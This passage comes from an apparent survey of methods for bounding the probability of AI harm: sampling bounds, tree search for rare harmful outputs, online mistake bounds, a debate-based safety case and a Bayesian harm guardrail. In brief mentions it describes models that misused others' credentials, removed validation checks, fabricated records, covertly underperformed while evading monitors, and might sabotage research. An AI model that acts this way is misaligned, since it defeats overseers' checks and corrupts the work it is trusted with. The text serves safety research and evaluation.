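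Compression bounds require more trials because, with no failures in the sample, the union bound replaces the 3 with the description length in nats plus 3. The total is about 66 million trials for the 80-bit guardrail adapter with its header, and 5.4 billion for the mathematics student model of Zhu and colleagues.

The grader has to be very accurate as well. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, people will have to check about 300 false alarms among the 3 million trials. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody knows to look for them. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could fail 100 times a day.

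### Searching for rare outputs

Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Nazeri and colleagues do this for one prompt at a time. They treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, with a probability given by the model. They assume that a harmful partial response stays harmful whatever is added to it. The total probability of the separate harmful branches found so far is then a lower bound on the true probability of harm. This bound holds with certainty, whatever method guided the search.

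The search uses a "harmful direction", which is the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful responses to the prompt minus its average on 64 harmless ones. The search favours likely branches whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the lower limit is still correct.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, and the binomial bound put the probability of one between 0 and about 5%. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower bound of $6\times10^{-7}$ at one temperature setting. In another experiment, the search found an odd, unlikely token after which the model gave a harmful answer.

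The search gives only a lower limit, so it can disprove a claim of safety but can't prove one. In the Llama experiment, the upper limit was still about 80,000 times the lower one. The keyword test is also crude. For a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, a response counted as harmful if it named Scapy, a general-purpose networking package.

An upper limit would require finding the safe branches too, since the probability of harm is at most 1 minus their total probability. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes similar bounds, which hold with certainty, on the probability that a model satisfies a safety property on a given prompt. Finding enough of the branches is hard when responses are long. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. It would take at least 38,000 responses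 that likely to account for nearly all the probability, and most responses are far less likely.

Another approach is to predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) do in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Often no unsafe response appears before the sampling budget runs out, so they borrow from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their method gives each prompt a lower limit on this number, and the limits are correct for a chosen share of prompts. If that share is 90%, one prompt in ten may produce an unsafe response sooner than predicted, and those could be the most dangerous prompts.

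Developers can also choose a harsher distribution. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, bounds the probability of a catastrophic response over chosen distributions of multi-turn conversations. OpenAI goes further by giving auditor agents a large computing budget to look for misbehaviour, and the agents change the task after each attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks and fabricated replacement records. But if such a search finds nothing, developers can't infer a failure rate from it, because the attempts are not a random sample of what users do.

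### Limiting total errors while training continues

Online-learning theory does not assume a fixed distribution. Cases arrive one at a time, in any order, and an opponent may choose them. After each case, the system receives the correct answer and can adjust.

Suppose the answers are yes or no, and one model $h^*$ in a class with prior weights $P(h)$ never makes a mistake. For each case, the system adds up the weights of the models that have made no mistakes so far and gives the answer with more weight behind it. Whenever that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to models that the system now discards. The remaining weight can't fall below $P(h^*)$, so the total number of errors is at most

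$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(h^*)}.$$

This is again the description length, so if an adapter with a 91-bit description were perfect, the system would make at most 91 errors, however long it ran. If developers checked only a random 1% of cases, the expected number of errors would be at most 9,100. Similar bounds hold when no model in the class is perfect. With $2^{80}$ models and a million cases, the system's expected number of errors is at most about 5,300 more than the best model makes.

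Marie Buhl and colleagues build on guarantees of this kind in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Developers train the agent through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in its answers and a judge decides who is right. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating implies that it is mostly honest, continued training keeps it honest during deployment, and some errors are acceptable in that setting.

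The last condition is essential because an online guarantee limits the number of errors, not their severity. All 91 errors could come at the worst possible moments. This may be acceptable in research, where one false result rarely does irreparable damage, but not for an agent that could cause a catastrophe in a single step. The guarantee also counts only errors that someone eventually detects. Covert underperformance like Astra's, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed, would lead to no correction.

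The algorithm also differs from real training. No computer can keep track of $2^{80}$ models, and gradient descent on a large network has no comparable guarantee. Buhl and colleagues therefore also need the agent to explore enough during training, because training can't correct behaviour that the model avoids trying. They present the argument as a sketch and list the research problems that would have to be solved first.

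### Bayesian bounds on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a limit on the probability of harm from each action that could be catastrophic. They consider a set of theories about how the world works, each with a prior weight $P(\tau)$, and assume that the true theory $\tau^*$ is among them. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the weights to $w_t(\tau)$. The observations may depend on one another and on the AI system's earlier actions.

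A version of their argument uses Markov's inequality once more. If the data come from the true theory, the probability that another theory gives them, divided by the probability that the true one gives them, averages at most 1. It follows that $1/w_t(\tau^*)$ averages at most $1/P(\tau^*)$. The weight of the true theory therefore falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ with probability at most $\delta$, and a stronger form of Markov's inequality, due to Jean Ville, extends this to all times at once. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

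$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau:\,w_t(\tau)\ge\delta P(\tau^*)}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},\tau).$$

A guardrail could block any action for which the right-hand side is too high. This amounts to relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and it requires no test distribution or sample of failures.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory has some prior weight. Nobody knows how much it has, so the developer must guess the threshold. Each theory must also describe harm in a way that matches what people mean by it. Finding the exact most pessimistic plausible theory is computationally infeasible for any realistic set of theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave practical approximations as an open problem.

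The guardrail may also block safe actions. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and $\delta$ is 0.05, so the guardrail considers every theory with a weight above about $5\times10^{-8}$. Suppose also that the true theory has since gained almost all the weight. A rival theory could be identical except that it predicts disaster from one action that nobody has tried, so no evidence so far can count against it. If describing this exception takes 24 bits or fewer, the rival stays above the threshold and the guardrail blocks the action, even if it is safe.
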